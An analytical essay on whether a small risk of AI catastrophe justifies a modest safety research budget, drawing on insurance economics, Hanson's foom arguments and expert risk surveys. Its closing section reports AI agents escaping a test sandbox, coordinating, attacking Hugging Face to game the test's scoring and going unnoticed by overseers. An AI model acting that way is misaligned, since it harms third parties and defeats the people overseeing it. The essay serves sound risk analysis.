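# Tail-risk insurance as a reason to give AI safety a small share of research resources

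## What is the insurance argument for AI safety research?

The insurance argument for AI safety research says that a small risk of an AI catastrophe justifies putting some research effort into preventing one. People who make the argument accept that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe. They compare the research to fire insurance, which a household buys even though it expects the house to keep standing. AI safety research is work meant to lower the chance or severity of serious harm from AI systems, especially systems that their developers cannot control. A catastrophe is harm to a large part of humanity, and an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

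Suppose a research director has $100 million to allocate and thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. She could fund capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. She could also fund safety research or useful near-term work, meaning research or services whose benefits arrive soon and don't depend on a catastrophe being possible, such as a better test for tuberculosis. These categories overlap somewhat, since a method for catching a chatbot's errors helps today's users and may also help with more dangerous systems later, but she still has to decide how much money to give each one.

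The director faces a tail risk, an outcome with a low probability and a very large loss. The standard way to weigh such a risk is to calculate the expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If she values the loss at $1,000 trillion, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $10 trillion. Her whole budget looks trivial by comparison, and most of the argument's appeal comes from this contrast.

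### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible.
2. The loss would be vast.
3. Research can lower the probability.
4. The cost of the research is small.

A minimal defence of the claim about probability is that nobody knows of a barrier in principle to machines that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Nor can anyone be confident that such machines are more than a decade away, or that humanity would stay in control of them. Putting the risk far below 1% would therefore require strong evidence. A sceptic can reply that the burden of proof lies with the other side, because nearly all decades pass without an invention of that size. Today's language models also lack abilities that such a machine would need, so the sceptic can argue that their progress is poor evidence that this decade is different. The director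 may be unable to defend her 1% against either side. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can defend a single probability for the outcome.

The size of the loss is less of a problem for the argument because of how its supporters define a catastrophe. But people disagree about how much weight to give the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

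Supporters tend to give little attention to the claim that research lowers the odds. They often tell people who are not pessimists that if humanity's survival is worth $1,000 trillion and the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, society should be ready to pay $1 trillion to fight the risk. The multiplication is correct, but the result is a willingness to pay, meaning the most society would give up to remove the entire risk, and no research programme on offer would do that.

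The director needs to know how much her next million dollars would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Suppose it removes one millionth of the risk, which takes 1% down to 0.999999%. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, that reduction is worth $10 million, ten times what she spent. If it removes only one part in a hundred million, the reduction is worth $100,000, a tenth of what she spent. The initial probability is 1% in both cases, so knowing it isn't enough to determine whether the spending is worthwhile.

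A Pascal's mugging is an argument in which a minute chance of an enormous payoff overrides every ordinary consideration. Critics sometimes dismiss AI safety work as a case of it, and defenders sometimes reply that the probability of doom is too high for the label to fit. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do good most effectively, argues that both sides are looking at the wrong probability. The author thinks the label concerns the chance that a person's effort makes a difference, and that this chance is not very small. One reader objected that everyone they knew who disliked giving to AI safety already reasoned this way, and simply thought the chance of a good influence was too low. The author agreed that this was the right thing to argue about. So a person can accept both a 1% chance of catastrophe and the stakes,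 and still decline to fund the research, for instance because they doubt that anybody can usefully study a machine that does not exist yet.

(Economists call spending that lowers the probability of a loss self-protection. Insurance in the strict sense pays out after the loss has happened.)

The relevant cost of the research is the good that the same money would have done elsewhere. Comparing its price with $1,000 trillion doesn't help the director choose, because nearly everything else the director could buy is also cheap by that standard.

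### Floor, ceiling and the rest of the budget

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from these premises, often in the same breath.

The most modest conclusion, the floor, is that safety deserves some resources. It follows if the first dollars spent on safety research do more good than the dollars they displace. This compares marginal returns, the benefit of the next unit spent, rather than the average benefit of all units. The floor uses all four premises but needs only a weak version of each. The director needs to know only whether the first million spent on safety would do more good than the least valuable million in her existing plans, not how much risk $50 million would remove.

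The four premises do not establish the ceiling, the claim that a small share is enough. If every million dollars of safety research, from the first to the hundredth, returns ten million, the director should spend the entire budget on it. A small share is enough only if returns diminish quickly, and people who recommend one usually leave this premise unstated.

In a hypothetical example, the first $1 million of safety research reduces expected loss by $10 million, as in the more favorable case above, while near-term work returns a steady $3 million for every $1 million spent. The director funds safety research until the next $1 million would do more good in near-term work.

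| Risk removed by each further million, compared with the million before | Where the director stops |
|---|---|
| Half as much | $2 million |
| 90% as much | $12 million |
| 99% as much | She never stops: all $100 million goes to safety |

The catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad in every row, and the first million spent on AI safety does the same good. Yet the share of the budget that should go to safety ranges from 2% to 100%.

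A small chance of a huge loss does not always justify even a small safety budget. If the probability in the same example is 0.1% instead of 1%, and research still removes the same fraction of the risk, the first million dollars spent on safety returns only $1 million. The same money returns $3 million in near-term work, so the director spends nothing on safety.

If the director in the top row instead makes the loss ten times larger, the right amount for her to spend rises from $2 million to $6 million. This is a problem for anyone who wants both a floor and a ceiling on spending, because raising the stakes strengthens the case for the floor but also increases the right amount to spend. Some supporters contrast the finite cost of caution with the near-infinite loss of extinction. Taken at face value, that contrast justifies spending everything. It supports a small share only if returns to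 safety research collapse almost at once.

The safety share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to AI safety research, and the total may be money, compute, staff or papers. The $2 million is 2% of the director's money, but it could pay for 5% of her staff and use almost none of her computers. The value of her funding also depends on what others have funded. If other organisations have already paid for the most promising projects, her first million goes to less promising ones, and she might reasonably give nothing while agreeing that the world as a whole should give something. Critics make this point when they say that AI companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously. It affects what the next funder should do but does not change the floor for society as a whole.

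The director needs further premises to claim that the $98 million left after the safety share should all go to useful near-term work. Near-term work has to be a better use of the money than capability research, protection against other disasters such as pandemics, or saving it for a later year. It also has to leave the risk of catastrophe roughly unchanged. If her near-term projects also make AI systems more capable, the $98 million could raise the probability of catastrophe by more than the $2 million lowers it.

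### Low odds and the case for waiting

The AI version of the argument owes much to a disagreement about how likely disaster is. In the late 2000s the economist Robin Hanson shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the few people writing about the dangers of AI, and the two debated a scenario known as "foom". Hanson thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did. The analogy with fire insurance is for people whose estimates are closer to Hanson's, since anyone who thinks disaster is likely doesn't need it. Hanson himself, however, did not draw the usual conclusion from the analogy.

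Hanson returned to the subject in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), which describes a scenario where a small team finds a big improvement to the design of its AI system. The improved system helps the team find further improvements, while everyone else, including rival AI projects, advances much more slowly. Within hours to months, the system outperforms the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving itself, and in effect takes over. Hanson stressed that this requires one initially tiny project to overtake everyone else combined. It is not enough for machines to become far smarter than people, for this to happen soon, or for an economy full of such machines to grow very fast.

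Hanson argued that without foom, AI systems resemble organisations. He thought firms, cities and nations were already more powerful and smarter than most individuals, yet had stayed mostly under control. Their owners have reasons to manage them well, and when owners fail, law, competition, social norms and politics restrain the organisations. Outsiders rarely need to inspect a firm's internal workings. Hanson saw no clear reason why these mechanisms should stop working for organisations that run on AI, and he asked why society should not mostly wait and deal with problems as they arise. Apart from foom, the only reason he could find for society at large to worry now was a wish to keep all future generations under the control of the present one, a problem he thought very hard and not obviously worth solving. He concluded that a low estimate of foom can imply "a much lower social value from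 working on AI risk now".

Hanson held to this view in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He said that people will know more about the problem later and that money spent today won't be available then, so anyone who wants a large effort now needs a compelling reason for the hurry. He agreed that AI would at some point be worth a fair bit of effort. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he put the probability of a version of the foom scenario at much less than 1%.

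Hanson's position is closer to a case for delay than for a modest annual premium. He can accept that the loss would be vast and that research could eventually help, but he disputes the assumption that research now lowers the odds more than the same money would later. A homeowner has to buy insurance before a fire starts, but Hanson is betting that there will be more warning of dangerous AI than of a fire. That is a reasonable bet for people who share his view of foom.

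*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, challenges the bet directly. It suggests that the warning signs that would make work worthwhile may already have appeared. It also cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who considers work on the problem urgent even though he does not think foom highly likely and almost certainly understands the trade-off between spending now and spending later. One respected researcher's opinion does not settle the matter, but it does count against the claim that foom is the main reason for society to be concerned now. Part of Hanson's case has also weakened since 2017, when he relied on how little anyone understood about the design and motivations of future AI systems. Researchers can now study capable systems, so they gain less by waiting than they would have then, whatever they think of foom.

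### Competition from likelier problems

Another objection doesn't depend on timing, and even people who worry a great deal about AI can make it. They agree that high stakes earn an unlikely scenario some extra attention. But they say that if all the scenarios in which an early general-purpose AI system makes sudden large gains had a combined probability of only 1%, those scenarios would deserve little attention, because too many urgent problems have a medium or high probability and nobody has the resources to concentrate on every speculative danger that reaches 1%. On this view, the case for AI safety has to rest on odds well above 1%, and the insurance argument is a poor substitute for showing that the odds are that high.

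The strength of this objection depends on what the competing problems are. If they are other near-term extinction risks of 1% each, there cannot be very many of them. Ten such risks, if independent, would give a nearly 10% chance that at least one occurs, and a hundred would give 63%. A world facing many such risks would already be in an emergency and would have good reason to spend much more on all of them. If the competing problems are more likely but smaller, such as malaria, the objection becomes a comparison of marginal returns, which requires more information than probabilities alone.

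The objection is stronger against a person choosing a career, who can concentrate on only one or two problems, than against a director or a government, whose budget can cover many. Spending $2 million on AI safety hardly requires neglecting malaria. Still, thirty speculative risks at $2 million each would take $60 million of the director's $100 million, so she cannot fund work on every danger with at least a 1% probability and has to ask what the $2 million would change in each case.

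## Is research that prevents a disaster really insurance?

Fire insurance pays for a new house after a fire but does not make the fire less likely. AI safety research is mostly self-protection, which makes a disaster less likely but does not compensate anyone if it happens. The reasons that lead a cautious person to buy insurance do not always lead them to spend money on self-protection.

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Market insurance moves money from the outcomes where nothing goes wrong to the outcome where something does. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller. (In everyday speech, the term means saving up to cover one's own losses.) Self-protection makes the loss less likely without changing its size. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of this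 literature, give sprinklers as an example of self-insurance and stronger locks as an example of self-protection. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

Most AI safety research aims to make a disaster less likely, as a lock makes a burglary less likely. For example, a method for detecting that an AI system is deceiving its developers would lower the chance that they lose control of it. Some of the research is closer to a sprinkler, which limits the damage once a fire has started. Work on how to shut down a system that has already escaped is of this kind.

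Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so when insurance becomes more expensive, people do more to shrink their losses. Insurance can either reduce or increase self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. People insured against burglary have less reason to buy a lock, because a burglary would hurt them less. But if the insurer charges less to customers with good locks, people may protect themselves more than they would if nobody sold insurance. No AI developer can earn such a discount for making extinction less likely, because nobody can sell insurance against extinction.

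### Why there is no market for extinction insurance

An extinction policy could not pay out, because neither the policyholders nor the insurer would survive. Insurance would also be hard to provide against a catastrophe that left some people alive. Cook and Graham (1977) point out in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* that insurance at a fair price, where the premium equals the expected payout, requires a large group of insurers whose total wealth stays the same whether or not the losses occur. One house fire barely changes the total wealth of a country's insurers, but a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would ruin them just as the claims came in.

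People can value protection against losses that they can't or wouldn't insure. Cook and Graham showed that a risk-averse person who can buy insurance at a fair price will fully insure a replaceable possession, but will typically buy less than full cover, and sometimes none, for something irreplaceable, such as good health or the life of a child. A household would want life insurance on each member equal to that person's net financial contribution plus funeral costs. By this reasoning, it would want a negative amount of insurance on a dependent child, yet parents will give up a great deal to keep a child safe. Cook and Graham proved that when people value an irreplaceable thing more as they get richer, the amount of fair insurance they would buy understates what a lower probability of loss is worth to them. Humanity's survival is surely irreplaceable, so the lack of demand for extinction insurance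 is very weak evidence of how much people should pay to prevent extinction.

Cook and Graham also discuss an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser that fits AI safety research better than a household policy does. A community without fire insurance pays $12,000 a year to hire a fire engine that prevents a yearly loss of $10,000. This can be sensible, because a fire would leave an uninsured family very poor. If the community could organise an insurance pool, the engine would be worth only $10,000 a year. The extra $2,000 is for avoiding the hardship of living without compensation. An AI disaster with survivors might justify a similar extra payment, but extinction would not, because nobody would be left to suffer the hardship.

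### Do cautious people buy more protection?

The insurance argument relies on the intuition that the more someone dislikes risk, the more they should spend on safety. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that this is true of self-insurance but not always of self-protection, on which a more cautious person may spend less.

Suppose two people each have wealth of 100 and might lose 90. One is risk-neutral and cares only about expected wealth. The other is cautious and has logarithmic utility, which means that losing half of what she has always hurts equally, whether she falls from 100 to 50 or from 10 to 5. If protection costs *c* and leaves a probability *p* of the loss, her expected utility is

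*p* × ln(10 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(100 − *c*).

Someone offers each of them two kinds of protection.

| | Pay 4 to cut the risk from 60% to 55% | Pay 5 to cut the risk from 6% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth, without and with protection | 46.0 and 46.5 | 94.6 and 94.1 |
| Expected log utility, without and with protection | 3.22 and 3.04 | 4.47 and 4.52 |
| Risk-neutral person | Buys | Refuses |
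| Cautious person | Refuses | Buys |

The cautious person turns down the first offer because she will probably suffer the loss anyway, and paying would then leave her with 6 instead of 10. That drop lowers her utility by 0.51, while falling from 100 to 96 lowers it by only 0.04. Weighted by the new probabilities, the payment lowers her expected utility by 0.30, while cutting the risk by five percentage points raises it by only 0.12. In the second offer, a loss would leave her with even less, 5 instead of 10, but the chance of a loss is only 1%.

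Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2015), in *The Value of Risk Reduction*, attribute the whole puzzle to the fact that paying for protection makes the bad outcome worse if it still occurs. Cautious people like market insurance because it leaves them better off in that outcome.

Risk-averse people can refuse to pay for prevention even when the price is fair. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives an example where someone with wealth of 200 can pay 30 to cut the chance of losing 100 from 65% to 35%. Paying leaves her expected wealth at 135 and the variance unchanged, but lowers her worst outcome from 100 to 70. People who particularly dislike risk at the bottom of the range of outcomes will refuse. Economists call this dislike prudence or downside risk aversion, and people with logarithmic utility have it.

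Peter also describes an impossibility result by the economists Sweeney and Beard. For any two people with different attitudes to risk, there is one form of self-protection on which the first would spend more and another on which the second would spend more. So a research director can't work out from advice to be cautious whether to spend more on AI safety.

### Low odds and near-total losses

The insurance argument works fairly well for its intended audience, people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. In the example with a loss of 90, the cautious person will pay more than the risk-neutral one for a very small reduction in risk if the initial probability is below about 17%. A 1% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is well under that threshold. The argument isn't aimed at people whose estimate is over it, such as 60%.

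However, the threshold falls as the loss grows. It is about 4% for a loss of 99 out of 100, and about 0.6% for a loss of 99.9. An AI catastrophe might well be as bad as a loss of 99.9, and a cautious person who thought it had a 1% chance would then value protection less than a risk-neutral person would.

I think this matters less than it appears to.

The calculation assumes that every dollar spent on protection would otherwise have reached the survivors. But if the director had left the research budget in the bank, a disaster that destroyed 99.9% of the world's wealth would presumably have destroyed most of that money too. The research would therefore leave the survivors only slightly poorer.

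Extinction leaves no survivors for the payment to make poorer. If the bad outcome in the first offer is extinction, paying 4 still cuts its probability from 60% to 55%, but the payment makes the cautious person worse off only if humanity survives. To keep everything else the same, we give extinction the utility she got from wealth of 10. Paying then raises her expected utility from 3.22 to 3.32, so she accepts the offer she refused before.

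Peter describes a case with the same mathematics, in which a client pays a lawyer only if the lawyer wins. In his analysis of the standard model, greater caution pushes a person towards less protection only because paying for it leaves them poorer if the bad outcome still happens. Without that effect, greater caution leads to more protection. This result would not hold for a person protecting only their own life, because their heirs would inherit less if the protection failed.

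This helps the insurance argument, but only slightly when the risk is small. At a 1% risk of extinction, a dollar of research still has an expected cost of 99 cents, because humanity will probably survive and could have used the dollar for something else. That one-cent reduction is too small to support the argument, which people sometimes make, that almost any spending to prevent extinction is justified because money is worthless afterward.

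### Research as an option

A fire insurance premium buys cover for only one year. Research produces knowledge that people can decide whether to use later, when they understand the danger better. This flexibility is valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

The economics of such choices owes much to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which studied the development of wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Courbage and colleagues give the example of a project that earns 1 immediately and later either earns another 3 or loses 3, with equal probability. Building now has an expected value of 1. Waiting gives up the immediate 1 but lets the owner build only after learning that the project will earn the 3, which raises the expected value to 1.5. Economists call the value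 of keeping this choice open quasi-option value.

A research director can buy something similar. Suppose she can spend $1 million to develop a method for controlling advanced AI systems. Using the method would cost another $5 million, perhaps because it makes the systems slower. If the systems turn out to be dangerous, it would prevent $30 million of harm. She thinks there is a 10% chance that they are dangerous, and she will find out before she has to decide whether to use the method.

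If she commits now to developing and using the safety measure, she spends $6 million for an expected benefit of $3 million. If she develops it now but uses it only if the systems are dangerous, her expected cost falls to $1.5 million, and she comes out $1.5 million ahead on average. So she can reasonably pay for research into a safety measure that she would be wrong to adopt today and will probably never use.

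However, if she could wait for the news and still develop the method in time, she would be $2.4 million better off. The option is worth buying now only if research started after the warning might finish too late. Hanson and his critics disagree about whether it might.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also supports actions other than research. Releasing an AI system that people could not control would be irreversible, so their argument applies most directly to delaying that release. Money spent on research is also hard to recover. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, notes that both the costs and the benefits of an investment or policy may be irreversible. That gives the director some reason to keep her $1 million until she knows more.

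Researchers learn a lot about AI systems by building and testing them, so a delay in building them would also delay some of the knowledge that was supposed to justify waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead. The prospect of learning also does not always favour caution. Courbage and colleagues describe a climate model in which expecting better information can make it right to emit more carbon dioxide now.

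### How far the comparison with insurance holds

The household and the research director both commit a known amount of resources in advance to deal with something they don't expect to happen. Neither has made a mistake merely because the disaster never comes. Supporters of AI safety research need this part of the analogy most, and it holds for self-protection as well as insurance.

But the household knows what it has bought. Its policy states what the insurer will pay, and an insurer with thousands of similar houses can use past fires to set a premium. The director has no contract and no record of past AI catastrophes. She could spend $2 million on research that turns out to be useless, and she would have nobody to claim against. (Like insurance, research might also encourage people to take more risks.)

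A household that buys insurance is the main beneficiary of its policy, whereas safety research that prevents a catastrophe protects everyone, including people who paid nothing. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) studied people whose protective spending also lowers the risk to others, and found that they spend too little if they cannot coordinate. An AI company that funds safety research is in a similar position, because it bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its competitors and the rest of the world. Companies could therefore spend far less on safety than would be best for society, even if they all judged the risk correctly.

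## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

The research director's 1% was only an example, and real estimates differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, known in slang as "P(doom)", at 99%, while Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

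### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About half of these researchers estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question sets no deadline, and it covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Most of the other researchers answered a slightly different version.

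| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy humanity, so the probability in the middle row should be no higher than the one above it, but its median is twice as high. Some of the gap may be chance, because different people answered each version, but naming a cause probably also made the disaster easier to imagine. Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress.

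AI Impacts, which runs this series of surveys, published the next one in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They gave a median date of 2042 for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

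On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median answer to the general question had doubled since 2023, but opinion may have moved much less. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds.

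In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. If the director trusts all the respondents equally, she would use the mean, about 18%, to calculate expected value. However, a minority with very high estimates accounts for much of that figure, and she may reasonably doubt that they should have so much influence on her budget.

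### Who answers, and what they know

The response rate of 10% could bias the results if worried researchers were keener to reply. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. It isn't clear which way this skews the results.

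*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question as the AI authors. Their mean estimate before the event began was 50.5%, about three times the 2023 figure. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, but the organisers also offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

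Researchers express much less alarm when survey questions are open-ended. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Only 3% of more than 4,000 respondents named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames its questions, and this result gives the objection some support.

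But the two results are compatible. A homeowner who has insured against fire probably wouldn't name it as her biggest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, a larger share than gave even a 10% chance of the worst outcomes. Some of them may have had nearer problems in mind, since 83% of respondents thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

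Field found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% of his respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The less worried researchers may not have considered the arguments, or people who already fear AI may be the ones who read about AI safety.

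*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the general question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, far narrower than the range of human answers. But the models were presumably trained on much of the same text, including articles about these surveys, so their agreement adds very little evidence that the estimate is accurate.

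### Experts and superforecasters

Skill at building AI is different from skill at forecasting. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that let the Forecasting Research Institute compare the two. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI and other risks. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them.

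The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2.1%. This tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so a large population living under the permanent control of machines would not count, which is one reason the figures are lower than those from surveys of published AI researchers.

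Months of argument did little to close the gap, and the participants' forecasting record since then has not shown whose estimates to trust. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it that year. This is some reason to think superforecasters underestimate AI, and perhaps its dangers. However, when the institute checked the near-term forecasts, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

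Other forecasts lie in roughly the same range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, the mean forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total existential risk over a century at one in six, with AI contributing about ten percentage points.

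NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another 10% estimate, but it measures something different. The MIT AI Risk Initiative consulted more than 270 experts, who estimated the chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A single very bad cyberattack could meet the financial condition without killing anyone, and it would be far less severe than the kind of catastrophe the AI authors had in mind.

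### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify such a probability.

An insurer can estimate fire risk by counting past fires, but an AI catastrophe has no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to count. A forecaster could look at species that died out after humans arrived, or at earlier technologies that humanity survived, but the estimate would depend largely on which they chose.

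A tested theory can sometimes support a prediction when there is no track record. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth without having seen that asteroid hit anything, because they have tested the laws of motion many times. Nobody has a tested theory of how advanced AI systems will behave or how societies will respond to them.

This leaves the forecaster's own judgement. People can reasonably trust a weather forecaster's judgement because they can check it against the weather every day, but rare events give them very little to check. Nobody could score the forecasts after human extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, that would favour the superforecaster over the expert by a factor of only 1.03, because the superforecaster's 0.38% risk of extinction implied a 99.62% chance of survival and the expert's 3% implied 97%. It would take about a hundred independent questions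 of the same kind, all without a disaster, to favour the lower estimate by 14 to 1.

Even people who give estimates can doubt them. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said in the interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

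Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero. They object mainly to burdensome restrictions on AI whose justification depends on a particular estimate of the risk, and they prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. Some safety research meets that standard, such as work that also makes today's systems more reliable.

A common reply is that a funder who refuses to state a probability still implies one when she sets a budget. In the director's example, the first $1 million of safety research removes one millionth of the risk of losing $1,000 trillion, while the same amount spent on near-term work returns $3 million. Safety research is the better purchase if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.3%. If she accepts the other figures and spends nothing on safety, she is acting as though the probability is below 0.3%.

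The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the probability estimate more reliable. It also works only if the director accepts the other figures. If she doubts that the research would help, she may spend nothing on it, even if she thinks a catastrophe is likely.

The table below shows how much the disagreement would change what she does. It uses three of the estimates as if they were answers to the same question, and keeps the rest of her example the same.

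| Probability of catastrophe | Spending if each further million removes half as much risk as the last | Spending if it removes 90% as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $1 million | $3 million |
| 3% (AI experts in the tournament) | $4 million | $22 million |
| 18% (mean of AI authors) | $6 million | $39 million |

The highest probability is 47 times the lowest, but if returns fall quickly, the largest budget is only six times the smallest and none exceeds 6% of her money. If returns fall slowly, she could spend anything from 3% to 39%. In this example, unreliable odds do more damage to the claim that a small share is enough than to the claim that safety deserves something. (Choosing a budget when people cannot agree on a row requires a decision rule as well as a forecast.)

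### What changed in 2026

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect the events of 2026.

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. It reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to get around it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, adds that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack,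 and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can get past the limits their developers set, work together and go unnoticed for a while, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to do well on a hacking test, and the harm was tiny compared with the death of a large part of humanity. Hacking a company is also far easier than defeating everyone who would try to stop an AI system from taking over.

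How much the director should raise her estimate depends on how much more likely such an incident is if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. If it is twice as likely, her 1% becomes about 2%, and if it is ten times as likely, about 9%. If careless testing would have led to the same incident either way, her estimate should hardly change. Nobody knows this ratio, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to her revised estimate as well as her original one.

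The incidents count more directly against waiting. Hanson's case for delay relied on dangerous AI giving more warning than a house fire does, and someone waiting for such a warning could reasonably treat these incidents as one.

METR also reported in November 2026 on how quickly Anthropic, another leading AI developer, was improving its models. In passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

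The evidence behind this is hard for outsiders to check. METR had unusual access to internal data and interviewed about 15 staff, but Anthropic could remove anything from the public version, and it removed most of what METR found most informative. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but warned that it might have missed one.

If the finding is right, dangerous systems could arrive sooner and researchers would have less time to prepare. This raises the chance of a catastrophe within ten years more clearly than it raises the chance of one ever happening. It also gives some support to the first part of the foom scenario, in which AI helps to improve AI. But Hanson's version requires one small project to overtake the rest of the world within months, and a doubling in one large company's rate of progress falls far short of that. METR measured how capable the models were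 becoming but did not measure whether people could control them.

That autumn, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considered the risk from current models low. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who had thought the problem urgent without expecting runaway self-improvement ("foom"), now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Both men know the subject well, but journalists have more reason to quote a frightening estimate than a dull one.

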